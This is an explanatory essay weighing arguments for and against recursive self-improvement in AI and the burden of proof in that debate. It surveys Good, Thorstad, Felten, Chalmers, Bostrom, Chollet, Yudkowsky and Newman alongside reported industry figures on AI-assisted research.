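# Whether AI can recursively self-improve, and who should have to prove it

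## What recursive self-improvement means and what "it can't" denies

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and several of the largest AI companies now pursue it openly. Doubters say that such a large claim needs strong evidence before people accept it. Their opponents reply that technologies have long helped improve themselves and that AI already speeds up AI research, so the people who say "it can't" should have to support their claim. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, so those claims need to be defined before the evidence is weighed.

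### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

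Good did not spell out one step in his argument, which Ord (2026) makes explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before. Good also started with a machine already better than everyone at everything. His argument doesn't cover what happens with today's systems, which are very good at some parts of research and poor at others.

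The weakest part of the argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine need not do so at an ever faster pace. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten illustrated this with chess. For more than 30 years the playing strength of chess programs rose in roughly a straight line, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. Machine design might be similar, with huge gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only modest gains in its skill as a designer. Felten worked out one such case, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and found that growth was barely faster than a straight line. Chess is only one game, and Felten did not claim to know that machine design resembles it, but the possibility is enough to show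 that ever faster improvement is not certain.

Economists have since generalized the objection. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give two reasons Good's intelligence explosion might not happen even after machines take over the research. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may run short of something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power or data.

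### How people improve a model, and where AI comes in

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, chips process enormous amounts of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. A developer who wants a better model can therefore buy more chips, buy better ones, or find methods that get more capability from the same chips.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough estimates for all three. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability) by about 3. Together these multiply effective compute by a little over eleven a year, which the report rounds down to ten. It says the efficiency gains came mostly from many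 small changes that accumulate, with only a few breakthroughs. This matters for RSI because small changes are the easiest kind for an AI system to contribute.

Finding those changes takes many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and nearly all the rest went into experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work as a chain in which researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs, and merge whatever works into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole chain. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

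AI now contributes to nearly all of these, though very unevenly. For design, Ord cites an AI system that found better training algorithms in 2016 and another that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, in 2022. For building and running, Futurism's *Creation Myth* reported that OpenAI's staff used early versions of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. For raw materials, Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already create or select better training data for their successors, and they note that AI has improved the circuits of production chips. Cunningham and colleagues add a slower route, in which a more capable model earns more revenue to buy chips and data for the next one.

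The exception is "decide". OpenAI found in August 2026 that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the same gap in the company's model, Claude, which can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI's targets reflect this distinction. The company says that in September 2026 it reached the stage of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

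### A ladder of claims

People use "RSI" for at least four different claims. From the most modest to the boldest, they are:

1. Weak recursion: AI serves as an input to making better AI, with people directing the work.
2. Strong recursion: AI plans and builds its own successor without human direction.
3. Self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and chips, stop growing.
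4. Intelligence explosion: AI capability rises extremely fast under its own power, or, in the strict mathematical sense, without limit in a finite time.

Weak recursion is common. Smiths worked iron with iron tools, and railway companies hauled the rails for new track along track they had already laid. Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably feed back into their own production in some way, and that AI has done so for a long time. There is no known case of strong recursion in any technology, and in the railway example people still planned the routes.

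Cunningham and colleagues do not use the term "strong recursion", but they define a related idea, "R&D automatability". To meet their definition, AI must be able to make improvements on its own that are at least equal to those of human researchers, and at equal cost. The cost requirement is easy to overlook, but it excludes a system that could do the work only at fifty times the price of a human team. Regulation or slow adoption might keep human researchers in their jobs even after R&D becomes automatable.

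The rungs of the ladder need not be reached in order. Suppose AI does all the research, and each new generation gets through twice as much of it per month as the one before. If each improvement of the same proportion takes three times as much research as the last, it also takes one and a half times as long to arrive. This is strong recursion, but progress is slowing. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much research, the wait shrinks by a quarter each time and progress accelerates. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast AI gets better at it. It doesn't depend on whether people are involved, so a fixed staff who still choose the directions could in principle oversee a self-sustaining acceleration.

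Definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen; the usual thought is that such a curve might fit events well for a while, until something stops it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a looser definition, under which exponential growth that no longer needs people is enough. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so the same forecast can count as an intelligence explosion under Field and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'.

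Whether RSI has already begun depends on which rung the term refers to. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May, and OpenAI's president had given a similar figure for OpenAI in April. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article published in June by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, while Anthropic said "We are not there yet". Neither company was disputing the other's facts. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and a company whose staff still direct the work does not meet that standard, however much of the code the model writes. Someone who uses the term as Ord does, to include cases where people do almost all of the work, would have to say that RSI began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer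 scientist at Cornell, says much the same in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), where he points out that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

It is more useful to ask how strong a feedback loop is than whether it counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term, once had to answer the remark that progress in chips is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much the pace of chip improvement would change if Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years out of date, or were given sealed computers from ten years in the future. If the pace would hardly change, the loop exists but is weak. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same question to AI by asking how much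 a given gain in one generation's capability adds to the next.

### Three ways of saying no

"It can't" is wrong if it denies weak recursion, which is already happening. If it denies strong recursion, it is a claim about every AI system that anyone could ever build, so it needs an argument that covers all of them, for instance that no machine could do some part of research. A list of things that current models do badly is not enough, because the next model may do them well. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can produce good research judgement, but even if they cannot, other methods would remain to be tried. A single system that designed and built a better successor unaided would disprove this claim.

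"It won't run away" is a different denial. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that feedback loops often produce spiralling growth, as they did in smartphone sales from 2010 to about 2015, and then meet a limit. For AI, the limit might be hardware, training data, or the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to do all of its own research one day.

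Nobody expects growth to go on forever, however, so showing that a limit exists proves little without showing where it lies. Ord points out that if capability levelled off only after rising by many orders of magnitude, most of the rise could still be explosive. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows at what point the frictions will begin to slow progress. To support "it won't run away", then, a sceptic needs measurements rather than arguments about what machines can never do. These would show how quickly the research is getting harder, how much a shortage of chips slows it, and how much each better model adds. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gathered evidence of this sort when it studied the pace of progress at Anthropic in 2026.

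"Not soon" is a claim about timing. It rests on trends, known obstacles and the record of past forecasts, which become outdated in a way that an argument from principle does not. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and found agreement that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it would happen. The sample cannot show what the field as a whole believes, because it leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, sought out many who had published on the subject or attended workshops on it, and spoke to those who accepted. But the sample did include academics who were sceptical of explosive growth, and even they did not think recursive improvement was impossible.

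Public doubters also tend to make one of these narrower denials. Of those quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Arun Rao of UCLA disputed the timing, expecting "a longer journey" than Anthropic does, while Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to limits in the form of "data and compute bottlenecks". The philosopher David Thorstad has made one of the fullest cases against an intelligence explosion, and he too stops short of "it can't". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, sets aside the objection that this will not happen soon, and attacks only the assumption of sustained, accelerating growth. These doubts place a burden on those who predict such growth, but Thorstad says outright that they do not make it physically impossible.

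### What the burden question asks

"Who has to prove it?" can mean either how much evidence should sway someone who starts out believing that AI can't recursively self-improve, or what justifies starting from that belief.

Working out how much evidence should change someone's belief is close to arithmetic. Evidence that is twenty times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false should raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. Two people who started at those probabilities would still be far apart, even though they had seen the same evidence and reasoned equally well. Someone who started at exactly zero, which is what "it can't" means taken literally, should not move at all, whatever turns up. According to Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, so that new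 evidence could still count.

Thorstad's version of the burden of proof uses the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability (its probability before considering the evidence). The rule is hard to dispute on this definition, but it only covers how to reason from a low prior, not whether the prior should have been low.

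A high or low starting probability needs its own justification, and each side has some. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require very unusual growth, which would have to be exponential or faster and continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. This is a reason to assign an intelligence explosion a low starting probability, but it doesn't apply to weak recursion, which is among the most common patterns in the history of technology. The opposing side often cites that history, which does justify a high starting probability for weak recursion. It lends much less support to the stronger claims, because iron and railways never designed their successors. Strong recursion and self-sustaining acceleration are the hard cases, where it is reasonable to ask either side to justify its starting probability.

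## The case for doubting it until strong evidence arrives

The people who have made this case most fully argue that runaway improvement would be a very unusual event, that anyone who predicts it should provide strong evidence, and that nobody has yet done so. They don't deny that AI can improve AI. Thorstad argues this case at the greatest length, in a paper first circulated as a working paper in November 2022.

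### Why the claim starts with low credence

Thorstad doubts that machines will quickly come to surpass people by orders of magnitude, and ordinary exponential growth would hardly produce such an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. Advocates therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps climbing and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. But Felten observed in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time.

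The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who measured the trend correctly in 1960 and extended it would have been badly wrong. So Thorstad doesn't think it's enough to show that AI is improving quickly now, that continued rapid growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it. Advocates must give reasons to expect rapid growth to continue as intelligence rises through many orders of magnitude.

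How unusual the claim looks depends on the comparison. A reader commenting on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, pointed to estimates that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. By those estimates, further acceleration would continue an old pattern, though the reader agreed that this alone would not imply a singularity in intelligence. Another reader asked why the growth had to last, since a few days of it might be enough for machines to surpass people. Someone in the thread replied that a short burst would resemble the population boom, which was impressive but not a break in history.

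That answer holds only for the very large break that Thorstad has in mind. A burst that left machines somewhat better than every human researcher would fall far short of it but could still matter a great deal. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a weaker version of the hypothesis from the strong one and argue that the weaker one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement as credible. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weaker version backpedalling and "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". If so, his low credence in the strong version doesn't automatically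 carry over to the weak one.

### Why improvement might slow down

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest discoveries are made first, and each later one takes longer. He cites falling research productivity in medicine, farming and computer chips. AI systems doing research would escape part of the problem, because they don't struggle as people do to master a growing stock of knowledge. But discoveries would still get harder to make, and even a small fall in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

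AI systems could keep designing better successors without human help, and their total improvement could still be limited. Suppose the first AI-designed generation improves on its predecessor by one unit, and each later generation gains 90 per cent as much as the one before: 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. After *n* generations the total gain is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 6.5 units after ten generations and 9 after twenty-two. The total never exceeds 10 units, even though every generation is better than the one that designed it.

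The ceiling depends on the assumed 90 per cent. At 99 per cent it is 100 units, and at 100 per cent or more there is no ceiling. Even shrinking gains don't always have one. If they run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. Ten units may also be a lot. If each unit is a doubling of capability, ten of them make a thousandfold rise, as much as some advocates of the singularity predict. The speed is also uncertain, since twenty-two generations take 22 years if each lasts a year but only five months if each lasts a week. Shrinking gains could therefore make self-improvement peter out, but we would have to measure them to know whether that would happen early or late.

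Harder problems don't guarantee shrinking gains either. A commenter on *Summary* noted that the research output of AI systems could rise faster than the difficulty of the research. Thorstad himself observes that many models used to argue for the singularity already include falling research productivity. Both sides accept that ideas get harder to find but disagree about whether the researchers can improve fast enough to compensate.

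Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks borrows arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a job takes ten hours and AI eliminates nine of them, one hour remains, so the job is only ten times faster. A smarter AI won't help further until someone finds a way to shorten that last hour. Thorstad sees possible bottlenecks in software, where people have worked on search methods and neural networks for so long that some of these techniques may be close to as good as they can get. He sees others in hardware, which depends on mines, factories and power supplies that nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

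Physical limits are a related worry. Chips already risk overheating, a new chip plant costs billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad accepts that engineers may find ways around these limits, but expects growth to slow while they look. These are good reasons to doubt that a rapid acceleration could last long, but they don't rule out a large one-off gain. If research ran ten times faster for a year, it would make a decade of progress.

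### When exponential inputs bring linear results

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used rose exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind hardware, then even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware, or something equivalent, to grow faster than exponentially.

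Felten had used chess to make a similar case in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, and explicitly stated the conclusion about the burden of proof. Felten begins by distinguishing exponential growth from an explosion. A savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. Computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold, but in Felten's view this hasn't changed the fundamental nature of human life, because people find it hard to turn more computing into more of what they value.

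In Felten's chess-like case, a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Writing *I* for intelligence and *T* for time, the assumption is

d*I*/d*T* = *k* log *I*,

where *k* is a constant. Over time *I* then grows roughly in line with *T* log *T*. Two machines show why this is barely faster than a straight line. Let one have an intelligence of a thousand units and the other a million. Their logarithms, to base ten, are 3 and 6, so the machine that is a thousand times more intelligent adds to its intelligence only twice as fast. In percentage terms it is improving five hundred times more slowly.

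Felten concludes from this that singularity theorists "have the burden of proof" to explain why machine design would have a strong enough feedback loop. Felten has a background in complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve as their resources grow, and on that basis finds it very plausible that machine design has sharply diminishing returns. But the calculation depends on the assumption about logarithms, and Felten offers chess as an analogy for that assumption, not a measurement of it. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think that faster growth is impossible.

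Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) records two objections from readers to the chess graph. One was that it left out the new program AlphaZero. The other was that a linear rise in Elo, the standard chess rating, should count as an exponential rise in quality. The Elo objection has some merit, because a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a lead of 1,000 points gives odds of about 300 to 1. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes more generally that growth can look exponential on one measure of intelligence and linear on another.

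This also weakens Thorstad's argument, because some of his linear trends are Elo ratings. But changing the scale doesn't help the other side. For the loop to accelerate, each better machine must produce the next improvement sooner, and the time between improvements doesn't depend on the scale used for intelligence. Chess ratings can't show whether that time is shrinking, because playing better chess doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs.

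### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

If the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion, their best arguments should be examined. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) is the best-known philosophical treatment of the idea. His argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent could then design a successor at least another 10 per cent better, so the gains would never shrink as they do in the 90 per cent example. As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought that their design abilities differed only slightly, but that this was enough for Turing to design the computer while the average person would design nothing of importance.

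Thorstad objects that the Turing example is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers, and Turing's achievements are themselves a reason to think the gap in design ability was large. Thorstad is persuasive because the thesis has to hold across many generations of machines, which a single case can't show.

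In a more detailed argument, Bostrom sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improvement, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If the machine does the work itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, then a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. When intelligence doubles, effort then doubles and recalcitrance halves, so the machine improves four times as fast.

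To argue that AI could become easier to improve, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which is roughly the past rate of improvement from Moore's law and better software. Constant effort would then produce ever larger gains. Thorstad replies that chips have improved far faster than intelligence has, and that the effort was not constant, since economists estimate that the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, has been rising.

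The point about effort is weaker than it seems. Bostrom counts effort per unit of intelligence, not per doubling. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, it would have risen more than a millionfold over those years, and even with an eighteenfold rise in effort, each unit would still have taken far less effort than before. Thorstad's objection holds only if intelligence rose much more slowly than the number of transistors. That is plausible, but it brings back the unsettled question of how to measure intelligence.

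Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on a whole library, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason for the gains to continue long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight, or a shift towards general reasoning, might be enough. Thorstad says this restates the hope that Bostrom needs to justify.

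Defeating these arguments removes two supports for the singularity hypothesis but does not refute it. Thorstad writes at one point that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", but his arguments support his more cautious final conclusion that substantial confidence in the hypothesis would be inappropriate at this time.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library for building neural networks, took a harder line in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. One of its arguments, if it worked, would come close to showing that such an explosion is impossible. Chollet held that general intelligence does not exist, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He argued that intelligence is always specialised, and that a human brain put into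 the body of an octopus might not survive for more than a few days.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The no-free-lunch theorem gives as much weight to worlds without any patterns as to the world people live in. A forecaster who accepted that weighting would treat every sequence of coin tosses as equally likely, and after a thousand heads in a row would still give tails an even chance. In the real world, a forecaster who learns from earlier tosses does much better, and one who can also spot repeating patterns does better still. Some methods are therefore more general than others across the problems that come up in practice. Yudkowsky is right about this, and the theorem doesn't show that AI can't improve itself.

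Chollet's argument from environment is harder to dismiss. He held that intelligence develops through a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that most of what people can do depends on books, tools and other people. He argued that a clever person raised in the jungle would achieve little, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world to match. In his view, it takes a whole civilisation to create AI, and a future AI would be one more contributor. Yudkowsky replied that humans differ far less from one another than from chimpanzees, so the limits of the cleverest person are weak evidence about the limits of machines. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that far surpassed human players of the board game Go after three days of playing only against itself, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo had started with records of human games.

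AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without an inherited culture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can quickly play many games against itself. AI research requires experiments on expensive chips, and it is often unclear which results would count as success.

Chollet and Yudkowsky came closest to a measurable disagreement over Chollet's statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who could think a thousand times faster but could run no new experiments outside their computers. He guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold, and that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. He had no data for either number, but if he is even roughly right, brains are a serious bottleneck, and faster thinking would speed up progress a lot, though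 by much less than a thousandfold.

Chollet had also argued in a 2012 essay that science advances at a steady pace even though the resources going into it grow exponentially. In 2017 he added that physics had progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Because science is perhaps the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, he expected such an AI to improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky pointed to world economic output, which has grown exponentially. That disproves Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but it doesn't disprove his claim about science, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about science's recent history.

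Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed about the cause of the slowdown. Yudkowsky blamed human bureaucracies and human brains, which can't hold everything and must learn it all again each generation. Chollet put more weight on features that any researcher would face, such as bottlenecks and diminishing returns. AI researchers might escape the slowdown if Yudkowsky is right, but they would run into it too if Chollet is. This is hard to settle from the history of science, because people did all the research until very recently.

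Neither essay gives its side's full argument. Yudkowsky said he was assessing Chollet's reasoning, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet grants in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* that recursive self-improvement is real, but he expects it to fall short of an explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His position is therefore the "it won't run away" view described earlier rather than the "it can't" view.

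### Feedback loops that level off

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, by the software engineer Steve Newman, opens with a parable about a small manufacturer that spends its profits on research. The research makes its factories more efficient and raises its profits, which pay for more research, until the company is making everything on Earth and colonising other planets. Real companies also reinvest their profits in research but don't grow like this, because a dollar of research may return less than a dollar. Newman imagines a firm with production costs of $10 million a year that spends $5 million to become 3 per cent more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover its money. Teachers also teach future teachers, and better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, yet neither loop has led to runaway improvement.

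If self-improvement takes off and then hits a limit, progress follows an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so a few years of fast progress can't show which kind of curve AI is on. Newman thinks AI will most likely follow a series of S-curves, with progress pausing each time an approach stops producing gains and speeding up again when researchers find a new one.

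Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet's version of this argument applies here too. A nuclear chain reaction is also a feedback loop, so many gentle loops don't rule out a violent one. Newman's examples are a reason to expect AI's loop to be gentle until there is evidence about the loop itself.

Newman tries to estimate the strength of the loop. Automating half the tasks in AI research would be roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating nine-tenths would be like having ten times as many. Full automation might multiply the workforce by a hundred. But the supply of chips for experiments would not grow as fast, and he cites an estimate that staff account for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them would free little money for hardware. He can imagine several years in which progress doubles, or a period in which AI only maintains the existing pace.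 For AI well beyond the level of today's best researchers, he thinks either a rapid acceleration or a stall is conceivable.

Unlike many sceptics, Newman also names the evidence that would change his mind. He would watch whether capabilities rise faster than research spending, and whether AI moves from routine coding to improving training algorithms and designing new kinds of network. He would also watch how much leading models still depend on data people produced, and whether AI researchers become much cheaper than human ones.

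### Premises from before AI did AI research

Some of the evidence in these arguments is now out of date. Chollet wrote in 2017 that the AI of the day was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images into categories. That is plainly untrue of the general-purpose models that now write code and run experiments. When GPT-4 was current, Newman believed that AI did only routine coding for AI developers and helped prepare some training data. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, quoted OpenAI as saying that its coding model Codex was accelerating research projects across the company. Newman's test about higher-level work is therefore at least partly met, though he considered it necessary but not sufficient for a takeoff.

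The trends that Thorstad and Felten rely on, in chess programs, weather forecasts and chips, are limited in a different way, because they come from decades when people did nearly all the research. They are still evidence about how quickly problems get harder, but not about what happens when the researchers themselves improve with each generation, which is the part of the loop that people most disagree about.

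The argument from shrinking gains and bottlenecks applies at any date, and some people still doubt recursive self-improvement now that AI does AI research. Nathan Lambert, who studies language models, accepts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models are becoming central to the development of their successors. He still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction reduces the gain from each round of self-improvement.

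## The case for expecting it unless strong evidence rules it out

People who expect AI to go on improving AI accept that the process has friction. They reply that every technology has met friction and many kept improving anyway, so anyone who says this process will stop should say what will stop it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Technologies commonly help to improve themselves.
2. Their gains commonly compound, as they did in computer chips under Moore's law and in the part of economic growth that comes from better technology.
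3. AI already helps to make better AI.
4. So we should expect the process to continue unless someone can name an obstacle and show that it binds, meaning that researchers can't get around it.

Writers cite different examples of technology helping to produce better technology. Tim Tyler, a commenter, made the remark about chip engineers using computers that Yudkowsky answers in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a longer chain, from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each invention helps people make the next. Deni Ellis Béchard quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but not yet self-improving AI.

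Yudkowsky (2013) makes the clearest demand that doubters name an obstacle, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He considers someone who accepts that chips have improved steadily under human engineers but expects them to become much harder to design just as AI takes over the work. He calls this expectation "a specific unsupported miraculous irregularity". The forum post *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* similarly argues that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve until it is far ahead of people, but allows that the first human-level systems may be too complicated and messy for self-improvement to come early.

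### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

Chalmers put the argument into philosophical form in a 2010 paper. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

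He supports each premise separately. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. They will probably use a method they can extend, because people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Biological reproduction also makes intelligent beings, but nobody can easily extend it. The last premise relies on Good's loop and on the proportionality thesis that Thorstad attacks.

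Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest, or a government ban. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that machines lacked the ability in the first place, so Chalmers has to argue against them and can't set them aside. In a post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took the phrase to cover anything that might get in the way. Chalmers explicitly rules out that reading, which would reduce his conclusion to the nearly empty claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it.

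The phrase moves part of the burden to the doubters. It isn't enough for them to reply that something might go wrong, because the conclusion already allows for that. They must reject a premise or argue that a particular defeater is likely. Chalmers sorts their options into three groups:

- Structural obstacles: intelligence is near its upper limit, people can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns diminish.
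- Correlation obstacles: the ability that feeds on itself, such as programming, doesn't bring other important abilities with it.
- Manifestation obstacles: these are the defeaters.

But Chalmers says that advocates must also make the case that none of these obstacles will arise, so his paper doesn't support putting the burden of proof only on doubters.

The phrase also weakens the conclusion. Prinz (2013) pointed out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Someone who accepts all three premises but sees a 70 per cent chance of a defeater can get no more than a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence from the argument. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines choosing not to build successors. He expected energy to last for many generations of machines, though he noted that most feedback loops in nature eventually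 stop for lack of resources. His conclusion could still be true if a shortage of chips stopped AI from improving itself, because the shortage would count as a defeater.

Two years later Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. He had wanted to make sceptics say which premise they rejected, and he judged he had partly succeeded, since three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with the argument in detail. None of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, although Chalmers thought his case might largely depend on it.

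### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's 2013 report is about that neglected premise, and its central concept is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more thinking ability a system gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

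That slow growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. Without them, a reaction with the same *k* would have doubled about every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate the arithmetic, not as evidence that AI will behave like uranium.

He thinks AI could get larger returns than history suggests, because people with essentially the same brains made all the technological progress on record. Farming, science and computers brought enormous gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI system could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all three.

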